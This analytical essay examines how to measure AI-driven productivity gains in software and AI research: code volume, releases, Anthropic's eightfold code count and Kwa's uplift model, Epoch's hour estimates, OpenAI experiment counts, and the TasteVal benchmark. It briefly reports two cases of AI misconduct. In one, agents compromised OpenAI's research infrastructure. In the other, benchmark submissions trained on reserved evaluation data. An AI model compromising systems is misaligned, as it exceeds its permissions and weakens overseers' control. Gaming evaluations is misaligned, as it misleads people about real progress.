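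DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) relies on the same survey for these findings and adds a financial model. It describes code as a liability and warns of a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking what AI has written. In its example, whose inputs are all assumed, a company's deployments rise 12% after it adopts AI, from 50 a year to 56, and its change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Failures therefore rise 34%, from 2.5 a year to 3.36. At four hours of downtime each and $100,000 an hour, the extra failures cost $344,000. Six additional features bring in almost $1 million, assuming a third of features succeed and each success adds 0.5% to revenue of $100 million.

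More recent data from companies that sell development tools are mixed. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analyzes 22 million automated build and test runs from August. The number of runs for unfinished features on a typical day had risen 40% since the first quarter, and success rates and recovery times had improved, but most teams were not delivering faster. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* cites a 66.2% rise in completed epics per developer. An epic is a large piece of planned work, so counting epics comes closer to measuring a product than counting lines of code does, though each team decides how large an epic is.

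### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

The best direct comparison of code with finished software comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year might have been using AI privately. They then estimated the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. For developers who adopted all three, the gains shrank at almost every step towards a release:

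| Output | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Lines of code also rose much more than releases within single generations of tools. Autocomplete raised lines by 228% and releases by 10%, while agents that work alongside a developer raised lines by 741% and releases by 20%.

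Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as review. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by A while the human work stays fixed, the next stage grows by:

gain = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the output it receives, and ρ depends on how easily that output can replace human work. Their estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, or a ρ of −3, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. With θ at 0.5, chosen here for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The Cobb-Douglas formula behind many estimates of R&D speedup has no such ceiling, so the two formulas give very different results when one input grows much faster than the others.

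The model probably puts the ceiling too low, because developers who save time on coding can spend some of it on review. The shrinking pattern also doesn't prove that review is the obstacle, because agents may write more lines for the same change. In that case, much of the 17.3-fold increase was not extra work. Line counts are a bad guide to releases under either explanation.

Release counts are also imperfect, because a team that publishes an update every month could put twice as many improvements into each one without changing the count. On the other hand, Brand (2026) notes in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that a release is often not the end of production, so the effect on new products may be smaller still. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had increased overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three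 months had not risen in any of the four. The data cannot show whether the additional apps were poor or users had not yet found them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most AI research code.

### What the additional code contains

Average line counts can mislead, whatever the code is for. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared 41 commits by the agent OpenHands with 58 human commits from the same projects. The median AI commit added 52 lines and the median human commit 28, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio of the means was 8.1 because of a few extreme cases, including one commit of 143,802 lines. Anyone who must use line counts should at least report medians.

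The effect of coding agents also depends on whether developers already used AI. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that agents raised lines added by 77% and commits by 36% in projects new to AI. Where developers already had AI in their editors, agents produced no clear increase in either. Code complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%. More complex code takes longer to understand and change, so developers may later lose some of the time they saved.

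A count of pull requests can hide a change in the kind of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its developers to double their output. Among pull requests with titles clear enough to classify, AI-labelled ones were 8 percentage points more likely than others to be bug fixes after the order. Developers might have been clearing a backlog of faults or repairing faults in recent code. AI tools may also word titles differently, so this classification cannot establish which explanation is right. Some evidence on quality is favourable, since developers in the open-source data reverted commits by Anthropic's Claude Code 32% less often than human commits.

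The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised code contributions by only 3.6%. Much of the AI's code evidently replaced code people would have written anyway. The tools have since become far more capable, so the 3.6% is out of date, but the distinction between replacing code and adding it still applies when a company reports that AI writes most of its code.

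### Code that researchers throw away

Researchers often write a script to test one idea, run it and never open it again. Some of the traditional objections to counting lines are weaker for such code, because nobody has to maintain it and it hardly matters if an agent made it twice as long as necessary. But nobody has much reason to keep it short either, so its length is even less informative than that of a commercial program.

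Checking code matters more in research than in product development, because a fault in a product often causes a crash or a complaint, whereas a fault in an experiment can produce a believable wrong number and lead a team to drop a good idea. The closest research counterpart to DORA's change failure rate would be the share of experiments that researchers have to rerun or withdraw because of errors in the code. An experiment that shows an idea does not work would not count as a failure if the code was correct. The counterpart to lead time is the time from proposing an idea to having a result that colleagues trust.

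The language paradox applies almost unchanged to research code. Once someone builds a good shared tool for running experiments, a colleague can test a new idea by changing a few settings instead of writing a program. The team runs more experiments with less new code, so its output measured in lines of code would fall.

Gains probably shrink between code and results in AI research, as they do between code and software releases, since OpenAI describes a similar chain of steps in its own research. The size of the drop may differ because research also depends on compute, so the 1.3-fold figure for releases is not an estimate of research progress. The nearest equivalent of a release would be a change that a company adopts in a main training run.

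AI companies also maintain long-lived code, such as the systems that keep large training runs going. Delivery measures suit this code well because a faulty update can halt a run and waste expensive computing time. Companies that report code volume could count this infrastructure separately from experimental scripts, since a rise in one means something different from a rise in the other.

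## How much research an eightfold rise in code implies

The best-known code count in AI research comes from Anthropic, which measures the lines of code each person adds to its shared codebase per day. Anthropic reports that this count stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code rather than just suggesting it. The count reached 2.5× its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8× in the first quarter of 2026 and 8× in the second.

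The second-quarter figure covers only part of the quarter, since Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported its publication on 4 June. Kwa notes that a simple exponential trend would put output above 10× by the end of June. Anthropic describes the baseline inconsistently, as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Kwa uses 2021–2024.

The definition of a contributor matters more. Anthropic divides total code by the number of "active contributors", meaning everyone who has authored code in the past twelve months. The result is a mean, although Anthropic refers to "the typical engineer". A few people who each run many agents could produce much of the increase while the median contributor's output rose far less. The mean also falls if salespeople start submitting small changes, and rises if occasional contributors stop, even if everyone else works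 at the same pace. The count also doesn't separate research from product work.

OpenAI's figures cover a different group. Its September report uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its November report tracks lines of code changed, which would normally include edits and deletions. An eightfold rise at one company may therefore not mean the same thing as one at the other.

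Anthropic calls its own figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" but gives no corrected number. Kwa tries to supply one.

### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Kwa treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The simplest version is the Cobb-Douglas form:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

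Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. In this form, the best way to divide the day doesn't depend on how fast coding is, so researchers who spent half their time on code before AI still do so afterwards. Other work gets the same hours as before. If AI does nothing to speed it up, its quantity stays the same, and only the code term changes. Multiplying code by a factor M then multiplies research output by M^β. Writing U for researcher uplift:

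U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

The assumption that people never change how they divide their time is unrealistic, so Kwa also uses a more general form with an elasticity of substitution, σ. This number describes how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. When σ is low, the two go together like left and right shoes, and when it is high, one can largely replace the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ = 1. If g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, then:

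U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Outsiders know neither g nor σ, but they do know M. For any assumed σ, the two equations together determine g and U. With β at 0.5 and M at 8, Kwa gets:

| Elasticity σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
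| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The assumed speedup varies enormously down the table, but the uplift barely changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers use the time they save on coding for something else. They would then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also give them much more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they shift most of their day to coding, so a modest speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

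These two effects cancel almost exactly at Anthropic's level of output. For values of σ near 1, Kwa derives the approximation:

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The squared term arises because a given speedup is worth more when people can easily shift towards the faster activity. The term −ln M has the opposite effect, because if people have shifted towards coding, the same number of lines implies a smaller speedup. The bracket equals zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. At M = 8 it is 0.08, so raising σ by one changes the uplift by about 2%.

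This is a coincidence, and it won't last if code output keeps growing. With β still at 0.5, Kwa's equations give an uplift between 3.2× and 4.9× for a sixteenfold rise in code, depending on whether σ is 0.5 or 2. For a thirtyfold rise, the range is 3.5× to 8.5×. Code output is still a better starting point than the coding speedup, because a twentyfold speedup per hour would be compatible with an uplift anywhere from 2.7× to 10.5× over the same range of σ.

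An eightfold rise in code rules out the extreme case in which code is useful only in fixed proportion to other work (σ = 0). Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day on each and now gets code instantly. The whole day is free for other work, which doubles, so the researcher needs only twice as much code. When σ = 0, M cannot exceed 1/(1 − β), however fast coding becomes, so reaching 8 would require researchers to have spent at least 87.5% of their time coding before AI. Kwa also considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible, because they require a coding speedup above 23× and leave Anthropic's contributors coding for less than 17% of their time.

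The estimate depends much more on β. If researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, the Cobb-Douglas uplift is about 1.9×, and if they spent 70%, it is about 4.3×. Kwa chose 50% because it is roughly the median of what people consider reasonable when asked, but is substantially uncertain about it. β is the weakest number in the calculation, but Anthropic could probably reconstruct it from calendars and activity logs showing how its staff spent their time in 2024.

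### How much of the new code is real

All of this assumes that a line merged in 2026 is worth as much as a line merged in 2023. Kwa considers several reasons it might not be.

AI may use more lines for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, ten people completed some tasks with AI and some without, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). They used early-2025 tools. If we apply the 1.83 estimate to Anthropic's eightfold rise, the rise shrinks to 8/1.83, or about 4.4×, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls to 2.1×.

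Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the count by more than about a factor of two, because of when the increase happened. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, output per person was only 2.5 times the old level. It then more than tripled in two quarters. Anecdotally, the newer models are not much more verbose than their predecessors, so verbosity can't explain much of that later growth. The argument is good, but as Kwa points out, people with so much code that they stop reading it won't notice that it has become bloated.

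AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa models this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in lines implies speedups of about 22.6× on low-stakes code and 2.8× on high-stakes code. Researchers then spend only about a quarter of their coding time on low-stakes code but produce nearly 12 times as much of it as before, and about four times as much high-stakes code. The combined value of the code rises 6.2-fold rather than eightfold, and the uplift is 2.49×. The uplift falls from 2.66× to 2.33× as the original low-stakes share rises from 30% to 90%, the range Kwa finds plausible. Adding the verbosity correction lowers the uplift to between 1.84× and 2.08×.

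OpenAI's data support the idea that AI helps more with some tasks than others, though they concern agents' success rather than speed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents had an estimated success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs without human help, but only 25% at writing code for running models and serving them to users.

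A third possibility is that people ask for code they barely need, as with the Cadillac tasks described earlier. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for visualising the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. Most METR staff get less than a 25-fold speedup on such work, so an hour spent on it produces at most what would have taken 25 hours by hand. They could have spent that hour writing core code by hand, so if they choose sensibly, the work should be worth at least 1/25 as much as core code for each hour it would have taken by hand.

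That floor is too low to settle much. If barely useful code is worth a tenth of ordinary code, it would have to make up more than 55% of everything Anthropic merges for the Cobb-Douglas uplift to fall below 2×. That share seems high, because merged code has to pass review and personal tools like Kwa's examples may never be merged. On the other hand, Anthropic describes staff using Claude for work that would not otherwise have happened. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API (the interface other software uses to access its models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic had never thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, and they improved a product rather than research.

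Finally, researchers may not divide their time sensibly. Directing agents can be more fun than planning an experiment, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Kwa attributes part of that mistake to inexperience with AI, a problem that Anthropic's staff do not have. But the method infers the value of code from people's willingness to produce it, so the inference fails if they enjoy producing it for its own sake. Kwa expects this problem to grow as uplift does, whereas verbosity should stay closer to a constant factor.

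These corrections do not change Kwa's view that uplift is probably above 2×. Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagree, finds an uplift of 2× plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. Rush argues that the real increase is closer to 2.5× if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value. Rush also has more doubts about which people the average covers.

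The table applies the Cobb-Douglas formula to each version of the increase:

| Real increase in code | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×, every line counts | 1.9× | 2.8× | 4.3× |
| 4.4×, after Kwa's verbosity correction | 1.6× | 2.1× | 2.8× |
| 2.5×, Rush's guess | 1.3× | 1.6× | 1.9× |

Rush's guess fits better with other evidence. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speedup in research engineering at 1.4× at the start of 2026, rising to about 1.6× at OpenAI and Anthropic. It counts meetings and design decisions as engineering, as well as typing code. The figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it matches the middle cell of the table's bottom row.

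Rush's guess also removes a conflict over σ. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of only 0.25 between extra code and the human work that follows it. If all of Anthropic's eightfold increase were real, an elasticity that low would mean that coding had become about 270 times as fast and took up 1.5% of people's time, which is hard to believe. If the real increase were 2.5×, coding would have become six times as fast and would take up about 20% of their time. Kwa's argument against strong complementarity therefore works only if most of the new lines are real, which is disputed.

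### Work that the extra code creates

Kwa describes the assumption that AI does nothing for non-coding work as pessimistic, and it is if AI speeds that work up. If AI made it 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would rise from 2.83× to 3.22×. But AI can also slow non-coding work, because somebody has to review what the agents write.

Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's account of a study of more than 700 software firms. After firms introduced coding agents, lines of code rose 30% and pull requests rose 23%. Pull requests took 49% longer to merge, and reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often. The rate at which firms completed planned features and other tracked tasks did not change by a statistically significant amount. The researchers found no evidence that those tasks had become larger or more complex,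 which could have hidden a gain.

In Kwa's model, 30% more code should raise output by about 14% when β is 0.5. An effect of that size could be hard to detect, so the study doesn't refute the model, but it does show a problem that the model leaves out. Anthropic describes the same problem in its own work, where human review has become a bottleneck even though an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. When Anthropic tested that reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

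With β at 0.5 and eight times as much code, review would have to halve the productivity of non-coding work to bring uplift down to 2×. Review alone probably hasn't reduced it that much. But correcting for verbosity lowers the increase in code to 4.4×, and then a loss of less than 10% in non-coding productivity is enough.

### Counting hours of work instead of lines

Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by estimating the engineering effort behind code in OpenAI's public Codex repository. The estimates cover April 2025 to mid-June 2026. For each of 7,524 merged pull requests, three language models from different companies estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch took the median of the three answers.

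The instructions tell the models to judge difficulty rather than length. Renaming something across 500 lines is quick, for example, while 60 lines of subtle logic can take a day. Epoch then divided each pull request's hours evenly among the days its authors worked on it, and added up each person's hours for each day. It limited the main analysis to 41 core contributors out of 497 accounts.

The study looks for days on which one person merged more than 24 hours' worth of work, since nobody could do that unaided even without sleep:

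| Quarter | Days of work observed | At least 12 hours' worth | At least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch's summary compares the first and last rows, a rise from 2% to 8%. The first row is the least reliable, because 2% of 101 days is only two days. The change is clearer between the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, when the share of days above 24 hours rose fivefold. Anthropic's code per person more than doubled between the same two quarters. The two measures come from different companies and use different units, so a peculiarity of one company's line count is unlikely to explain both increases.

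The level of the estimates is less reliable than their direction. The three models ranked pull requests almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the median estimate is double the true figure, a "24-hour" day contains 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer could do without AI. Epoch reran 20 pull requests with more reasoning time and found a median change of about 10%, and also giving the models the full code changed almost nothing. These reruns show that the estimates are stable, but they don't test accuracy. METR found that similar estimates fell within a factor of two or three of human ones, but its models read full transcripts of agents' work, so Epoch doesn't rely on that check.

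Another weakness is that Epoch infers working days from the timestamps on saved changes. An engineer who worked for a week and saved everything on Friday would appear to have done a week's work in a day, whether or not they used AI. Epoch also calculates its margins of error as if every day were independent, although all the days come from the same 41 people.

The method also does not fully remove the effect of verbosity. The models estimate the time needed to reproduce the exact change that was merged, so if an agent wrote 300 lines where 150 would do, the estimate includes the effort of writing all 300 by hand. A more basic problem is that an engineer without AI would have built less, or built something simpler. Epoch therefore presents its figures as an upper bound on the time saved. Codex is also a product for writing software, built by people who presumably use it heavily, so even a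 perfect measurement of their work would be weak evidence about researchers training models.

Estimated hours are still better than lines of code for comparing periods in which coding style has changed. A company could apply the same method to its private repositories and have engineers estimate a random sample by hand, a check that Epoch lacked.

### The share of code that AI writes

Companies often report the percentage of their code that AI writes. At Anthropic, this was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. The company's leaders have said 90% or more. Anthropic says their figure is higher because it includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only code merged for production and misses some of what Claude wrote.

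Arithmetic suggests that 80% is too low. If output per person is eight times its old level and Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times what an average contributor produced before AI. People at Anthropic are surely not typing more code by hand than in 2023, so much of the remainder must be Claude's unrecorded work, or files that other software generated automatically, which Anthropic also counts as not written by Claude.

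The percentage of code written by AI is informative while it is low, but near 100% it barely changes as output grows. Suppose each person writes a fixed amount by hand and AI writes the rest. A rise from 50% to 90% then means that total output has grown fivefold. A rise from 99% to 99.8% also means fivefold growth, but in practice errors in attributing code would hide the difference.

A high share of AI-written code doesn't imply a large gain in output, since AI may be replacing code that people would have written anyway. At Anthropic, AI was writing most of the code by the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and still was two quarters later, when output had reached 8 times. A safety threshold at 95% AI-written code could be triggered years before research accelerated sharply or shortly afterwards, and the percentage alone would not distinguish the two cases.

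### What code volume can bound

If every new line were as valuable as an old one and researchers did nothing but code, an eightfold rise in code would mean an eightfold uplift from coding agents. Researchers also do other work, so the uplift should be well below eightfold, and 4.3× is a reasonable ceiling if coding took up at most 70% of researchers' time. This ceiling covers only gains from writing code, and AI could also raise research output by suggesting better experiments.

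There is no comparable lower bound. Someone who accepts Kwa's value of 50% for coding time can get below 2× only by discounting the new code by more than half, which requires a specific claim about padding or waste that Anthropic could check. If researchers instead spent 30% of their time coding, the estimate is below 2× without any discount. Even the undiscounted 2.83× corresponds to an R&D speedup of only about 1.8× in Greenblatt's formula.

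The code count is more useful for tracking one company over time than for establishing how much research it does at any one time. If Anthropic's output per person doubled again under the same definitions, verbosity would be a less likely explanation than it was in 2025, since AI already writes nearly all the code. But σ would matter more to Kwa's estimate than it does now, so the company would need to measure how its researchers now divide their time, which Kwa points out would narrow down σ. Figures for the median contributor, with research code separated from product code, would address much of the rest of the dispute, and Anthropic could produce them from records it already has.

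## Whether more experiments and ablations mean faster discovery

Experiments are closer to discovery than the code that runs them. In AI research, an experiment usually means training or testing a model with something changed and comparing the result with an unchanged version. A researcher can run many more experiments in a week when agents write the code, start the runs and read the logs. Whether the researcher also discovers more depends on what the experiments test and how well small tests predict results in a full-sized model.

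### OpenAI's experiment counts

OpenAI has tracked experiments per active experimenter since January 2025. The number rose through 2026 as Codex adoption grew, and it reached a record in August. But the company noted that its available compute had also grown significantly, and more compute allows more experiments with or without agents.

Part of the August record may reflect work on safeguards rather than on better models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Until 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs that tested safety and security improvements, and the count may include those runs.

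By November, experiments per researcher had apparently almost levelled out, according to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion of the charts in OpenAI's second report. Use of coding agents had risen about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had followed the same trend. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use rose from a little over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is two doublings in about two months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

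Grendel1209 treats the November report as evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should have sped up a lot too. The flat experiment count supports this argument only if experiments per person rise and fall with progress. The claim that the count was flat also rests on one reader's description of a few months on a chart.

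A shortage of compute could explain the plateau. Agents can prepare an experiment in minutes, but it still occupies processors for hours or days. O'Shei (2026) writes in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster labour shifts the pressure to hardware and to checking results. OpenAI's researchers quickly found other uses for most of the computing power that the August restrictions on Astra freed up, so they almost certainly had a backlog of work.

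Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. In Greenblatt's formula, when labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute contributes 45%. METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, and applying that split leaves 44% for AI itself. If a company expanded compute this way and its experiments stayed the same size, the number of experiments would keep rising. A plateau in OpenAI's experiment count would then suggest that its compute had not kept up with its agents.

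However, the size of experiments may have changed. If the average experiment uses twice as much compute, a company can double the total compute it uses for experiments without running more of them. Researchers might well prefer larger experiments once agents have taken over the routine work involved.

Many of the extra tokens may also achieve little. In interviews reported by The Rundown AI, some OpenAI staff criticised agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". But an agent that watches a training run and catches a fault may save an experiment, even though the tokens it uses don't add one. The dollar figures also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, since OpenAI values usage at its public prices.

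The average number of experiments per person can also flatten or fall while the total grows. Suppose 100 people run ten experiments each, and agents then enable 50 colleagues who had never run any to run four each. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,200, but the average falls from ten to eight.

The compute explanation has the most evidence behind it, since OpenAI describes compute as a limit that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing how much compute each experiment uses and how long experiments wait for processors. Long waits with no change in compute per experiment would indicate a shortage, while a rise in average compute per experiment would directly explain the flat count. If tokens were being wasted, neither figure would need to rise.

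### What an experiment count leaves out

Most obviously, a count of experiments leaves out their size. A team that runs 100 tests of 10 processor-hours each and one of 10,000 processor-hours has run 101 experiments, but the largest one used 91% of the compute.

Duplicates and failures inflate the count as well. If an agent restarts a crashed run five times, the log may show six experiments that together produced one result. Fifty runs at slightly different settings may answer a single question. A negative result, by contrast, can be very valuable if it stops a team from using a month of compute on a bad idea. An experiment's value depends on whether its result could have changed what the team did next, which a count doesn't measure.

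*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments, separately from how well they code. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. The same coding agent carries out the experiments in every run, using a single H100 (a data-centre processor), and reports back so the model can decide what to try next. An attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in choosing experiments, and the best human attempt on each of eight tasks served as the baseline.

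Their main measure, which they call a compute multiplier, is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of compute and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2×. It covers compute for experiments, not the training compute of a finished model. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3× (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

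Since December 2025, the best models' compute efficiency in matching the expert's result has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of compute, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models are therefore improving much faster at matching the expert's result with less compute than at surpassing it. The tasks are deliberately easy to check and give quick feedback, so the gains may be smaller on research where a result takes weeks to interpret.

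These findings make experiment counts a problematic measure of progress, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them to reach the same result. If an AI company's agents improved as they did on TasteVal and the company kept its goals fixed, it could run fewer experiments while its research got faster.

It also matters whether experiments run in sequence or all at once. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that serial and parallel compute are not interchangeable. Someone who runs 100 experiments in ten rounds of ten can use each round to plan the next, while someone who runs them all at once learns nothing until the end.

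Earlier agents show that a lot of activity can produce few results. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent improved on the existing baselines in just one of 15 evaluations and completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks on average. Typical failures included overconfidence in weak hypotheses and difficulty coordinating parallel experiments. More computing power does not fix these failures, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested systems that go from an idea to a finished paper, concludes that compute was not the bottleneck. The success rate in ResearchGym is out of date because newer models far surpass the ones its agents used, and even with those older models, one run beat the solution from a paper that a leading machine learning conference had highlighted. A company that counts experiments would still want to know how often its agents fail in these ways.

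Some apparent successes are also invalid. For TasteVal, an AI auditor looked for submissions that broke the rules, and people confirmed each case. The most common violation was training on the data reserved for checking progress, which makes a method look better than it is. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from the current leading models, but a company's internal count would include rule-breaking runs unless someone looked for them.

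### Ablations

Researchers run most experiments to find an improvement, and ablations to find out what caused it. Suppose a team changes the training data, the learning rate and the model's architecture, and the new model scores four points higher. Removing each change in turn might show that the data accounted for all four points. The team can then drop the other two changes, which would have complicated later work for no benefit, and look for further gains in the data.

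Ablations make other findings more trustworthy, but they rarely produce a new improvement. Their number also depends on how thorough someone decides to be. For a method with ten parts, removing each part once takes ten runs, but testing every combination takes 1,024. Running each combination five times to average out random variation takes 5,120. Before agents, researchers had limited time and ran only the ablations they thought they or their reviewers would need, whereas an agent can set up hundreds overnight.

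The extra runs can still be valuable. Two parts of a method may do the same job, so that the gain disappears only when both are removed. A team that removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing such pairs becomes practical when ablations take few resources.

More experiments and ablations also produce more false findings. If a team tests 100 parts that do nothing, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, it should expect about five of them to look important. Someone then has to repeat those tests or reject the results, which could widen the oversight gap that Chan and colleagues describe. A company that reports experiments should count ablations separately, because a jump in ablations could mean that its researchers are checking their work more carefully rather than discovering more.

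### Screening ideas with small tests

No company can afford to try every idea in a full-sized model, so researchers test ideas on small models first. A simple calculation shows how much they gain from testing more ideas.

Suppose a team has n ideas whose true values at full scale follow a normal distribution. Each idea gets one small test, and the scores have a correlation of r with the true values. An idea that scores x standard deviations above average on the test then has an expected true value of r × x. The team picks the idea with the highest score, so:

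expected gain = r × expected maximum of n normal draws

The expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table gives the expected gain from the winning idea, in standard deviations of true value:

| Correlation r | 10 ideas | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 1.76 | 2.27 |
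| 1.0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

With a correlation of 0.5, testing 1,000 ideas instead of 10 roughly doubles the gain, from 0.77 to 1.62. A perfect test would achieve almost as much with 10 ideas, at 1.54. A team with 100 ideas would gain about as much by raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.65 as by finding 900 more ideas.

Running more tests can reduce the expected gain when compute is fixed. Suppose a team uses its compute budget on ten tests with a correlation of 0.8, for an expected gain of 1.23. If it runs 1,000 tests instead, each gets a hundredth of the compute. If that lowers the correlation below 0.38, the expected gain will be smaller than with ten tests.

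The calculation also assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the first ones. If 1,000 ideas from agents are on average one standard deviation worse than ten from experienced researchers, the one picked as best has an expected value of 0.62 at a correlation of 0.5, below the researchers' 0.77. And if the 1,000 are really 100 slight variations on each of ten ideas, the gain will be much closer to the gain from ten ideas.

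In practice, though, teams rarely choose a winner after one small test. Suppose a team gives 1,000 ideas a small test with a correlation of 0.5, then tests the best ten at full scale. The expected value of the final winner is about 2.7, compared with 1.54 if the team had picked the ten at random. Small tests therefore help a lot when the team can also test the most promising ideas at full scale. Without the full-scale tests, the expected value falls to 1.62.

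AI could also help researchers choose which ideas to test. Chan and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Better predictions could let a company reject weak ideas without testing them, so it might make more discoveries while running fewer experiments.

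### The comparison with drug discovery

Drug research produced fewer new drugs per dollar even as making molecules became faster and testing them became cheaper. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) estimated that new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. From the mid-1990s, automation cut the cost of testing molecules against a protein about tenfold. Yet the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending halved roughly every nine years from 1950, an inflation-adjusted fall of about 80-fold.

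Poor screening was only one possible cause of the decline. Scannell and colleagues also blamed regulators' growing caution, companies' habit of adding staff and spending, and the need for each new drug to beat a growing number of effective older drugs. Still, the decline shows that a huge increase in cheap tests does not necessarily lead to more finished products for the same money.

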